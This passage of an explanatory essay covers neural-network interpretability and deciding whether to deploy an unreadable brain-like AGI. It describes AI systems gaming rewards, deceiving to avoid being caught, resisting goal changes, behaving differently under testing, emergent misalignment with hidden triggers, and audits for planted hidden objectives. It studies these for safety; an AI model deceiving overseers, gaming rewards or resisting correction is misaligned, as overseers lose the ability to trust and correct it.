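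| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, as in a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Several influences between regions, some of them real | In Pitfall, the method missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the other registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals exist, but they don't explain how the chip computes |

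Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from chips in many ways, but several of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of part and behaves the same way every time. A better objection is that the experiment was too crude. The simulation only started up the games, which uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording think disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum. They also suggest that someone who understood binary numbers could look for an adder and might well find it.

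The experiment therefore shows that complete data and standard methods are not enough without a good idea of what to look for. Marr had given a similar warning about nerve cells. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues applies his three levels to artificial networks, using the example of a model that writes grammatical sentences. At the algorithmic level, a researcher might claim that the model finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then picks a matching verb. At the implementation level, the researcher might claim that certain units represent singular and plural. He, Achterberg and colleagues think that researchers who study AI systems have concentrated on finding such units and have spent too little time on what problem the system solves.

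### A circuit that nobody designed

Engineers arranged the 6502 so that they could understand it. Adrian Thompson's 1996 paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes the evolved circuit that Byrnes later cited. Nobody had planned its layout.

Thompson used a chip whose cells software can rewire, and made 100 of the cells available. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. The circuit had to time the tones using cells that each pass on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

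A string of 1,800 bits specified each design. The computer started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and scored the result. It then bred new strings from the better ones, with occasional random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant and looked for the largest set he could hold this way without affecting performance. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed (Byrnes's post gives 37). Some of these had no connected path to the output. One was essential even though nothing used its output. Thompson suggested that such cells affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic effects.

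The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, but made mistakes when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cold evening. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another 100 generations of evolution produced a design that worked perfectly there.

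Anyone can read the 1,800 bits (225 bytes), but they don't explain the behaviour, because it also depends on properties of the silicon that the bits don't specify. Thompson points out that human designers avoid this problem. They divide a system into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and repeat this at larger and larger scales, but evolution doesn't work this way.

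If brains also rely on such side effects, as Byrnes suspects, they matter most to a team building an emulation, which has to decide what to leave out. A learning algorithm written as ordinary software runs on chips designed to keep such effects from changing the result, so what it learns can use only the numbers in memory, although those may still be hard to read.

### Reading a network completely

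*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete explanations of how a trained network works. The network is a very small transformer that learned to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which is 17 more than 113, so the answer is 17.

The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised the pairs it had seen but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

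Nobody told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues found that it treats each number as an angle. For a whole number k, let

w = 2πk / 113

The network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which fix a point on a circle, and does the same for b. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

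This gives the angle for the sum. To score a possible answer c, the network turns back by the angle for c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights.

A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is 2π × k(a + b − c)/113, so the cosine equals 1 only when k(a + b − c) is a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, a + b − c must itself be a multiple of 113. Only one value of c from 0 to 112 satisfies this, and it is the correct answer.

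One value of k would therefore be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would have cosines almost as high as the right answer's. With k = 14 and the sum 70 + 60, the wrong answer 9 makes k(a + b − c) equal to 14 × 121, or 1,694, which is one less than 15 × 113. The cosine for 9 is 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer.

The network solves this by adding five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five cosines equal 1 at the right answer, while at a wrong answer some are high and others low. The table shows this for 70 + 60, with all waves weighted equally and the totals calculated before rounding.

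| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 2.59. The trained network doesn't weight the waves exactly equally, but as long as all the weights are positive, the total still peaks at the right answer.

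Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation in several ways, because such an explanation would be easy to invent after noticing a few waves. A sum of the five predicted cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five waves from the output, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except those five.

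For 433 of the 512 units in the network's main processing layer, a simple formula with a single value of k accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in the unit's activity. When the researchers replaced these units' activity with the formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change.

This account let them detect progress that did not show in the network's answers. They went back to earlier stages of training and tested how well the network would have done using only the five waves. It had begun to build the general method after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before its accuracy on new pairs improved. Its accuracy improved suddenly when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

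The network did one task, the researchers knew what it was, and mathematicians had long understood the kind of waves involved. Even with these large advantages, the work took a lot of manual effort and left a small part of the network's activity unexplained.

Their account may not apply to every network that does the same task, so a team can't assume that one reading will cover every copy it trains. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the mechanism transformers use to pass information between positions in the input, can add without these identities. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in image-generating networks that learned to add numbers presented as pictures. *A Toy Model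 of Universality* (2023) points out that this wave analysis is specific to modular addition, so researchers who study other operations need other mathematics.

### How far have people read large models?

Large language models have billions of weights and do many tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that for decades most people thought such systems were impossible to read. He argues that recent research, much of it done by Anthropic, has begun to change this, though he admits that his own experience has shaped his view of the history.

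He and his colleagues describe the assumptions behind most of this work, known as mechanistic interpretability. Researchers assume that a network represents the world as features, such as a type of edge in a picture or the idea of the Golden Gate Bridge. They also assume that weights link the features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits occur in different models. A feature doesn't usually correspond to a single unit, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things.

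To separate them, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of patterns:

activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. There may be millions of patterns, but training keeps nearly all the f's at zero for any given text. Researchers look at the texts in which a pattern is strong and try to identify what those texts have in common. In 2024, Anthropic found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

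A list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, which replaces part of the model with more readable features and diagrams how they affect one another on a given prompt. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed features for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

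Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the diagrams covered only a small part of what the model was doing, and they didn't explain how attention selected which words to use. A person needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words. The partly rewritten model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. These results are for one model from 2024, so they don't show how well people can read the models of 2026.

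Circuit tracing also showed that a model's description of its own methods can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the answer and separately worked out that the last digit must be 5. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the usual method of carrying the one. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published research on verbalizable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. If a program could report its own states reliably, people would have much less to decode, but the addition example shows why they would have to check each report against the program's internal activity.

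Researchers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tested them for detecting harmful requests. A much simpler method, which looks for a single direction in the model's activity, worked better on new kinds of request, and the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. Another group found that the autoencoders produced seemingly interpretable features even from transformers with random weights, so being able to label a feature neatly does not prove that the network learned the concept.

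Defenders reply that the Google DeepMind test involved looking for something the researchers already had in mind, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. The distinction seems fair. A team reading a recovered program would need to do both kinds of search, but it should run the same analysis on an untrained copy before trusting what it discovers.

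OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read. In November 2025 its researchers described small transformers trained with nearly all the weights fixed at zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. In one, they could trace how the model stores whether a quotation in a piece of code opened with a single or a double mark, and uses that to close it correctly. The circuits for such simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. But the sparse models took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones, so it would hardly be practical for a team to build its main program this way.

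A team could also have other AI systems read the program. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT2-XL. It then had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activity from the explanation alone and compared the prediction with the neuron's real activity. Only about 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more out of 1. Researchers later found that even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in were often wrong, and that changing the neurons often did not have the effects the explanations implied. Newer systems should write better explanations, but people will still need tests that don't depend on the system that wrote them.

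### How to test an explanation

Suppose the mouse team claims that its program chooses a turn by comparing the remembered lengths of two routes to the food. The team could build a maze with two routes of almost equal length, write down which way it expects the simulated mouse to go, and then run the program. This test is useful, but many wrong explanations would pass it. A model that only imitates the program's choices might make the same prediction.

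A harder test is to change the program from inside, as the team did with the cells for the food's location. Here the team would increase the activity of the units that supposedly hold the length of the left-hand route and see whether the mouse turns right. The team should also say in advance what will stay the same, such as the mouse's walking speed. When Jonas and Kording disabled transistors, they found that a game stopped, but they had made no prediction about why. Removing part of the power supply would also have stopped the game.

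A further test is whether someone can repair the program. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether the methods of his field would let a biologist fix a radio. He imagined researchers shooting metal pellets at identical radios and recording which kinds of damage caused which faults. They might list many essential parts and still be unable to fix a broken radio. Similarly, knowing which parts of the program are essential might not be enough to fix the mouse that keeps running into a dead end, and a good repair should not make the mouse worse at anything else.

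The most demanding test is to write a replacement by hand. Jonas and Kording describe a version of this for the brain, in which researchers understand a region well enough to replace it with a synthetic component. Nanda and colleagues came close with the 433 units they replaced with formulas. Replacement has worked much less well in larger models. When OpenAI researchers passed GPT-4's activity through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth as much computation.

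The person who writes the replacement must work from the explanation. Otherwise the team could train another opaque network to copy the part without learning how it works. The replacement should also work on inputs that nobody used to write the explanation, because a part may do one job on familiar inputs and another on new ones.

Researchers can also use an explanation to design a new system. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) starts from the account of modular addition and restricts a network's structure to give it less freedom to memorise, predicting that the network can then skip the long memorising phase. An explanation that supports such predictions is more useful than a label, even if it applies to only one type of problem.

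### Byrnes's four objections

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes warns against relying on interpretability alone to make a brain-like AGI safe. He pictures the AGI's knowledge as an enormous collection of unlabeled entries. He thinks people might understand any one of them, given enough time.

A charismatic salesperson may use thousands of small tricks that no one, including the salesperson, can describe. Byrnes expects the learned content of a brain-like AGI to include many things like this.

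A team could reply that it doesn't need to explain every trick. It might be able to recognise that the program is trying to persuade someone without knowing why a particular pause or phrase works. Whether this is possible depends on how the program stores its skills. A rough reading may be enough if persuasion has a clear sign in the program's activity, but if the skill consists of thousands of unrelated habits, the team may recognise only the ones it has seen before.

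Byrnes also asks how people will cope with millions of entries if each one needs careful study. Studying 10 million entries for two hours each would take 20 million hours, or about a year's work for 10,000 people. Checking only a sample would probably miss rare problems. If ten of the entries were dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including any of them.

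AI systems could do most of this reading, starting with the entries most likely to matter instead of sampling at random, so the number of entries would be less of a problem. Knowing whether to trust the results would be harder. The team could hide known features in a test program and measure how many the AI finds, much as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed testing brain-tracing software on artificial tissue. A good score would be encouraging, but the real program might contain kinds of features that nobody thought to hide.

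His third objection is that a brain-like AGI would keep learning, so an explanation that was correct in the morning might be wrong by the evening. People would have to keep pausing the program to read it again. Most current language models avoid this problem because their weights stay fixed during use.

The addition network offers a partial answer. Once Nanda and colleagues understood how the trained network added, they could measure how that method developed throughout training without analyzing the network afresh at each stage. A team might likewise track the known parts of a program as it learns and study only what has changed. But Nanda and colleagues used the finished network to decide what to measure, and a program that is still learning has no finished version. They also had no general way to predict when a new ability would appear. And one new belief can change how the program uses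 many old ones, even if the old entries stay the same.

Finally, Byrnes expects competition to put careful developers at a disadvantage. If one company keeps pausing its AGI to read it, a less careful company may let its own run at full speed and get ahead. This is an objection to relying on companies to read their programs voluntarily, even if reading were perfectly reliable. Better tools could weaken this objection by shortening the pauses, and companies might accept some delay if reading also helped them fix faults. Governments could also require every company to pause for reading, but then success would depend on enforcement.

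Byrnes supports interpretability research as one part of a larger plan. His objections are strongest against a promise to read the whole program, and much weaker against a team that wants to answer a few important questions and can tell when its methods have failed.

### Would a brain-like program be easier to read?

Some people expect a brain-like program to be easier to read than a language model because brains have a more regular layout. The substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain, is in much the same place in everyone and does similar work. Long-range connections mostly form before birth and change little afterwards. If a reverse-engineered program kept this layout, its builders would know roughly where to look for the parts that handle vision or movement. In a language model, a skill can be spread across many layers, and it might be somewhere else in a second model trained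 on the same text.

The layout would help researchers find parts of the program, but it would help much less in working out what those parts mean. An artificial network also has fixed connections, and it can learn almost anything through changes in their strengths alone. Knowing which part of the cortex handles language doesn't reveal what someone is about to say. Similarly, averaging the activity in each region of the 6502 microprocessor revealed rhythms but didn't explain how the chip worked.

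Another advantage of a program built on Byrnes's scheme is that its reward signals would come from readable code, separate from what it had learned about the world. People could inspect this code directly, but they could not learn from it what is rewarding to the trained program, as in the example of shame in front of an admired scientist.

Language models also have advantages for people trying to read them. They work in words, and many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning may be incomplete or false, as in the addition example, but it gives people somewhere to start. A brain-like program might do most of its thinking without words. It would also keep learning while people tried to read it.

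Byrnes calls the comparison a red herring, since people would have to overcome his four objections whichever kind of program was easier. He is right if the question is whether a particular program is safe. A team that has not yet chosen its design has more reason to care about the comparison, because it could build in separate parts with narrow connections between them and test whether the program still learns well. Thompson's account of how engineers design circuits supports doing this from the start. But the least specialised parts of the brain may also matter most for general intelligence, in which case the team could not divide up the part it most wants to read.

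How easily a team can understand the program may depend more on how the team built it than on how closely it resembles a brain. An emulation would copy whatever tangled mechanisms evolution left in the brain, along with everything that brain had learned over a lifetime. A team that wrote the learning algorithm itself would start with code it understood. It could save and test copies from the first day of training, and so begin studying the program before it had learned much.

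## Deciding whether to run a program nobody can read

Suppose the team's program converses, plans and learns a new job about as well as a person. The team understands the source code and a few parts of the learned content, and so far it has run the program only in tests. It must decide whether to let the program do real work, with an internet connection and people who rely on it. To decide, the team needs to know what the program will try to achieve and whether that could change, but not details such as how the program recognises a face.

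### Aims that nobody can write as code

An engineer can write a reward for anything the code can measure directly, such as a charged battery or the press of a button, but a reward for "Tell your owner the truth" is much harder to write. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2026) imagines designers who have set out their intentions in a 700-page book of philosophy. He says nobody has any idea how to turn such a book into code that gives out rewards.

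The difficulty comes from learning from scratch. Such a program stores the ideas of truth and of an owner only as learned patterns. These patterns don't exist when training begins and the reward code is already running, and a second copy trained separately might store the ideas differently. A programmer who wants to reward honesty therefore has nothing in the program for the reward code to refer to.

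Designers usually reward something that tends to accompany their aim, rather than the aim itself. Byrnes repeats the story of a Soviet shoe factory whose bonus depended on how many shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. Similarly, a program trained to survive in Tetris learned to pause the game forever.

A program with human-level intelligence would understand what its designers intended, but it wouldn't necessarily adopt that aim. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive and say that they created us and intended us to eat our children. We would refuse even if they could prove it.

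Rewards also don't determine which aim the program learns. Suppose the team subtracts a point whenever it catches the program lying. The table compares the signal the program receives with the signal expected under each of two possible aims.

| What happens | Signal in training | Expected under "don't lie" | Expected under "don't get caught lying" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tells the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
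| It lies and the team notices | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| It lies and nobody notices | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The rule "don't lie" doesn't fit the last row, because nobody punished those lies, but "don't get caught lying" fits every row. More training of the same kind could therefore strengthen the unwanted aim of not getting caught.

If people could find the pattern in the program that stands for deceiving someone, the code could penalise that pattern whether or not anyone noticed the lie. Byrnes thinks rewards based on a program's thoughts, and not only on its behaviour, are the only hope for making a brain-like AGI safe. He also expects many plans of this type to fail. One danger is that the program would learn to deceive people in ways the detector misses, because training would favour those ways.

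Some useful rewards are risky in themselves. A program with a strong curiosity drive, for instance, might satisfy its curiosity at people's expense. Byrnes thinks developers could switch the drive off once the program was intelligent enough. They might have to find the right moment by trial and error, using programs that could already be trying to deceive them.

### Aims that tests do not reveal

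Trial and error works well for today's simpler programs. One program learned to score points in a boat-racing game by steering its burning boat in circles. Its programmers could see the fault, so they could change the reward and train it again.

Byrnes expects this method to fail once a program is good enough at planning. Suppose its aim is to cure cancer, and it predicts that its programmers will give it a different aim. It would cure less cancer after the change, so it will prefer a plan that prevents it. The same reasoning gives the program grounds to gain money and copy itself, whatever its original aim was. A program that reasoned this way would behave well in tests until the team could no longer stop it.

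This argument holds only if the program's preferences are mostly about results in the distant future. Byrnes notes that people have many other kinds of preferences, such as following a rule for its own sake, and he thinks a brain-like AGI could too. So the danger is not inevitable, but a team that can't read the program's aims will have trouble telling whether it accepts correction or is waiting for a chance to resist.

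Good test results offer limited assurance even if the program isn't hiding anything. If it misbehaves with probability p on each task, independently of the others, the probability that n tests all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5 per cent. After 3,000 tests without a fault, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But 10,000 copies doing 100 tasks a day each could still fail 1,000 times a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are spelling mistakes, but not if they are attempts to break into other computers. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the program's real work. If the program can recognise a test and behave differently during it, extra tests of the same kind provide almost no further evidence of how often it will fail in real work.

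### Aims that change after the tests

A program that learns as the brain does will keep learning after the team has approved it. Byrnes describes an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, decides that everything has a mind, and stops valuing people above rocks. The example is fanciful, but people also have to rethink their aims when their beliefs change, as when someone loses their religious faith and can no longer aim to get into heaven.

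A more ordinary case is an AGI whose aim is to do what its owner wants. At first it may model the owner as having one consistent set of wishes. As it learns more psychology, it discovers that these wishes conflict and depend on the situation. The instruction hasn't changed, but it is no longer clear what the program should do to follow it.

Early in training, the program's aims are close to random, but it isn't competent enough to stop people changing them. Later it may be competent enough, and the team must hope that by then it wants people to be able to correct it. Byrnes calls this a "terrifying handoff" between two reasons for thinking the program is safe.

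As a precaution, the team could stop the program from learning once it has passed its tests, as developers do when they fix a language model's weights. This would make the tests more relevant, but the program would lose much of its usefulness for learning new jobs. The team could instead save a copy on the day of the tests and let it veto important decisions by the current version. However, the older copy might fail to follow the newer one's reasoning, or the newer one might trick it. Regular retesting would help only if the program changed slowly.

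### A readable recipe with an unexpected result

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a language model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of writing code with security holes. Afterwards it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when people asked it about other things. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, puts the rate of such answers at 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

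The effect seemed to depend on the intention that the examples implied, because most of it disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same insecure code as material for a security course. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular marker, so a tester who didn't know the marker would probably have missed the problem.

Anyone could have read the training code and all 6,000 examples without finding a word in favour of dictators. The experiment is good evidence that people can't predict what a system will learn just by reading its learning algorithm and training data.

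Nadaf looked for the cause inside a model with 14 billion weights, before any harmful training. He had the model process the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in its internal activity gave him a small set of patterns related to the speaker's character. When he blocked these patterns throughout a narrow course of training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking randomly chosen patterns made no difference. Adding the character patterns to a model without the harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

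These results suggest that the model could already behave like a reckless character and that the training brought this out. But they come from one researcher and one model, and blocking the patterns also prevented the model from learning its narrow task. Editing the weights after training didn't remove the problem. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of the security-course version. His models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the security-course version. He did find the expected difference in the first adjustment to the weights, but it was small.

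Other evidence suggests that a model's internal activity can give warning of misbehaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activity on the test questions before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This could help a team choose between training plans. But the team would have to know which kind of misbehaviour to look for, and researchers began to study emergent misalignment only after Betley and colleagues found it.

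### Searching a model for a planted aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports a test of whether people can discover an aim that a model hides. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to give whatever answers the automatic graders in its training would score highest, including answers that exploited the graders' supposed quirks. They also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim then tried to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

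This supports giving auditors more than chat access, but it doesn't show that the successful teams succeeded because they could read the weights. They could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the quirks.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it any number of times. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and often got stuck on its first idea. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. In one investigation, an agent used interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking questions. Success depended heavily on such tools and on a search of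 the training data. Anthropic warns that it also used this game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on new cases.

A larger experiment was less favourable to reading a model's internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

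The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool had a second AI system write many opening passages for the model to continue, and raised the figure to 58 per cent. Tools that examined or changed the model's internal activity did worse. They raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one of the easier groups, models trained on documents describing the behaviour and then given the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations. One tool, which pushed the model's activity in a direction associated with honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3 per cent.

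The investigator was part of the problem. Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests, but the investigator used them too little or couldn't pick out the useful parts. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger investigator or a person might get more from the tools. Even the best tool lost most of its advantage on the models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. If a model developed a hidden aim by itself, nobody would have chosen that aim to be easy to find.

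Access to the training data is the easiest part of this evidence for a team to act on. The team should record everything its program learns from, since someone may later need to search those records to find where one of the program's aims came from.

### From language models to brain-like programs

Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. Byrnes argues that this largely explains why they tend to follow instructions in a common-sense way, and that a brain-like AGI would lack this advantage because it would learn mainly from rewards. If he is right, years of well-behaved chatbots would be weak evidence that a brain-like AGI is safe. But developers also train current models with rewards, so the two kinds of system may differ less than he suggests.

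The same argument limits what Betley and colleagues' experiment shows about brain-like programs. A model that has learned to imitate millions of writers can switch from imitating a careful writer to imitating a reckless one. A program that learned from its own experience might understand what a reckless person is without having learned to behave like one. Narrow training could still have broad effects on such a program, but we can't use the rates from language models to estimate how often.

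Some auditing methods may not carry over to a program reverse engineered from the brain. The best tool in AuditBench asks a model to continue passages of text, which would reveal less about a program that does much of its thinking without words. Searching the training data should still work for a program trained on recordings, but the records to search will keep growing once the program is learning from its own work.

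The result was surprising because people who knew the learning algorithm and the data still could not foresee what the model would learn. That difficulty is what carries over most clearly to reverse engineering the brain, since copying a brain's learning algorithm would not remove it.

### Trusting people, drugs and copies of people

People often rely on things they can't explain. Parents leave their children with teachers without knowing how the teachers' brains work. Doctors used aspirin for more than seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that people should expect no more from an AGI than from well-behaved humans and trained animals, whose behaviour is acceptable almost all the time to almost everyone it affects. On this view, people could trust a program with a good record even if nobody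 could read it.

The comparison with drugs helps, but a program, unlike an aspirin tablet, could change after the trial or act differently because someone is watching. A good record can also mislead people when conditions change. Thalidomide seemed unusually safe when doctors began prescribing it as a sedative in the late 1950s, but nobody had properly tested its effects in pregnancy, and thousands of babies were born with severe malformations before its makers withdrew it.

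People are less predictable than tablets, but we know a great deal about them from living with them. A dishonest employee has one body, needs sleep and can go to prison. A program with the same faults could be much harder to contain if it ran as 10,000 copies.

An emulation could be easier to trust if the team chose to copy someone with a long record of kindness and good judgement. An accurate copy should inherit that person's motives along with their memories, and the person's friends could help judge whether it did. This argument doesn't apply to a recovered learning algorithm, which would be more like a newborn. It is also much weaker for a network that merely imitates someone's behaviour, since similar behaviour can come from different motives.

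But a small copying error could change a person's motives while leaving their intelligence intact. A minority of patients who take Parkinson's drugs that act on the brain's dopamine system begin to gamble compulsively. An emulation with a comparable fault might still remember its childhood and pass every intelligence test. The fly and worm models described earlier left out neuropeptides, which shows how easily builders can omit a kind of signal that matters.

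If measurements are missing, the team may train the missing parts until the whole program works well. This makes the program more capable but not necessarily more like the original person. In the model of the fly's visual system, versions that detected motion almost equally well contained cells with opposite preferences. A similar mistake in an emulation's motives could go unnoticed for a long time.

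Even a perfect copy would be in circumstances no person has faced. It might have no body and no legal rights, it might meet thousands of copies of itself, and it might be able to edit its own mind. Much of the original person's good conduct may have depended on family, work and the law, so their record would be only partial evidence of what the copy would do.

Speed would make supervision harder. An emulation that ran 100 times faster than a person could do 100 days of thinking between daily inspections. Early emulations may be slow, however, as the human-scale simulation at Fudan was, and a team could limit a faster program to human speed or below.

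An emulation could build up its own track record. The team could run it slowly for short periods and give it work in which mistakes do little harm, while people who know the original look for differences. Of the programs nobody can read, an accurate emulation of a trustworthy person is therefore the best candidate to run. But to check that its motives match the original's, the team would have to know a lot about how motives work.

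### Does studying the brain make the danger greater?

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, warned in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that emulation research might first lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular brain. Its builders might understand it only partly, and it wouldn't have the motives of a person they trusted. Bostrom added that even successful emulation might not end the danger, since people could go on to build other kinds of AI and face a second risky transition.

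Partial results will probably arrive first because some parts of the brain are easier to study than others. A company could use a learning rule discovered in the cortex long before anyone maps a whole human brain. If the company didn't know how the brain produces compassion, it might build a program with much of a person's intelligence but no concern for others.

Byrnes shares the worry about the order of discoveries but supports mapping the brain's wiring. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he argues that wiring diagrams would explain more about the brain's motives than about its learning algorithms. A map of an adult cortex would mostly show what the animal had learned, while a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would show innate circuits directly. A reviewer of the essay adds that an AI might study an emulation to infer what people value.

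The MICrONS map of mouse cortex fits the first half of this argument, because it revealed patterns of connection but no learning rule. For the second half, wiring alone doesn't determine what a circuit does, so researchers would also need recordings and experiments to discover what each circuit rewards. If Byrnes has underestimated what wiring reveals about the cortex, faster mapping could help people build AGI before they know how to make it safe.

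Mineault and colleagues' 2024 roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, starts from the observation that people can cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without taking too many risks, understand what others mean, and cooperate. It assesses several ways to give AI systems similar abilities, including copying the brain's architecture, training models on recordings of brain activity, inferring the brain's objectives, and using neuroscience methods to read artificial networks.

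Only some of these approaches would make a program easier to understand. A model trained on brain recordings might respond to strange images more as people do, which would make it more reliable, but its weights would be just as hard to interpret. Resembling a person is also not enough to make a program safe, since people lie and start wars. Inferring the brain's objectives is more relevant to choosing a program's aims, but the team would still have to decide which human drives to copy.

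In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose that the US government spend $150 million over five years on complete wiring diagrams of five small mammal brains. The animals would be a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a tree shrew (which is territorial), and a naked mole-rat (which lives in a highly cooperative colony). Researchers could then compare the diagrams to look for circuits that all the animals share and for differences that might explain their social lives.

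Marblestone and Payne expect such circuits to provide a reference design for the rewards in AI systems. The proposal would give researchers much better evidence about a neglected part of the brain, but a circuit that makes a vole loyal to its mate is very different from code that makes an AGI considerate towards strangers. Naked mole-rats, for example, cooperate within their colony but may attack members of another. Both men also have a stake in the method. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which set up a project to make brain mapping cheaper, and Payne leads that project.

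AI may also change what researchers expect from a brain map. Jain and Lichtman (2026) propose that it will help them define "understanding" the brain in a new way, based on function, and allow sophisticated simulations of its circuits. A simulation that predicts behaviour well would be valuable to a team deciding whether to run a program, even if nobody could explain it. Its predictions would have to cover the unfamiliar situations where the program might do the most harm.

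The order of the work therefore matters as much as the amount. Research on the brain's rewards is more likely to reduce the danger if it comes before a complete account of how the cortex learns. Byrnes and Marblestone both favour that order, but developers don't have to follow it.

### What a safety case asks for
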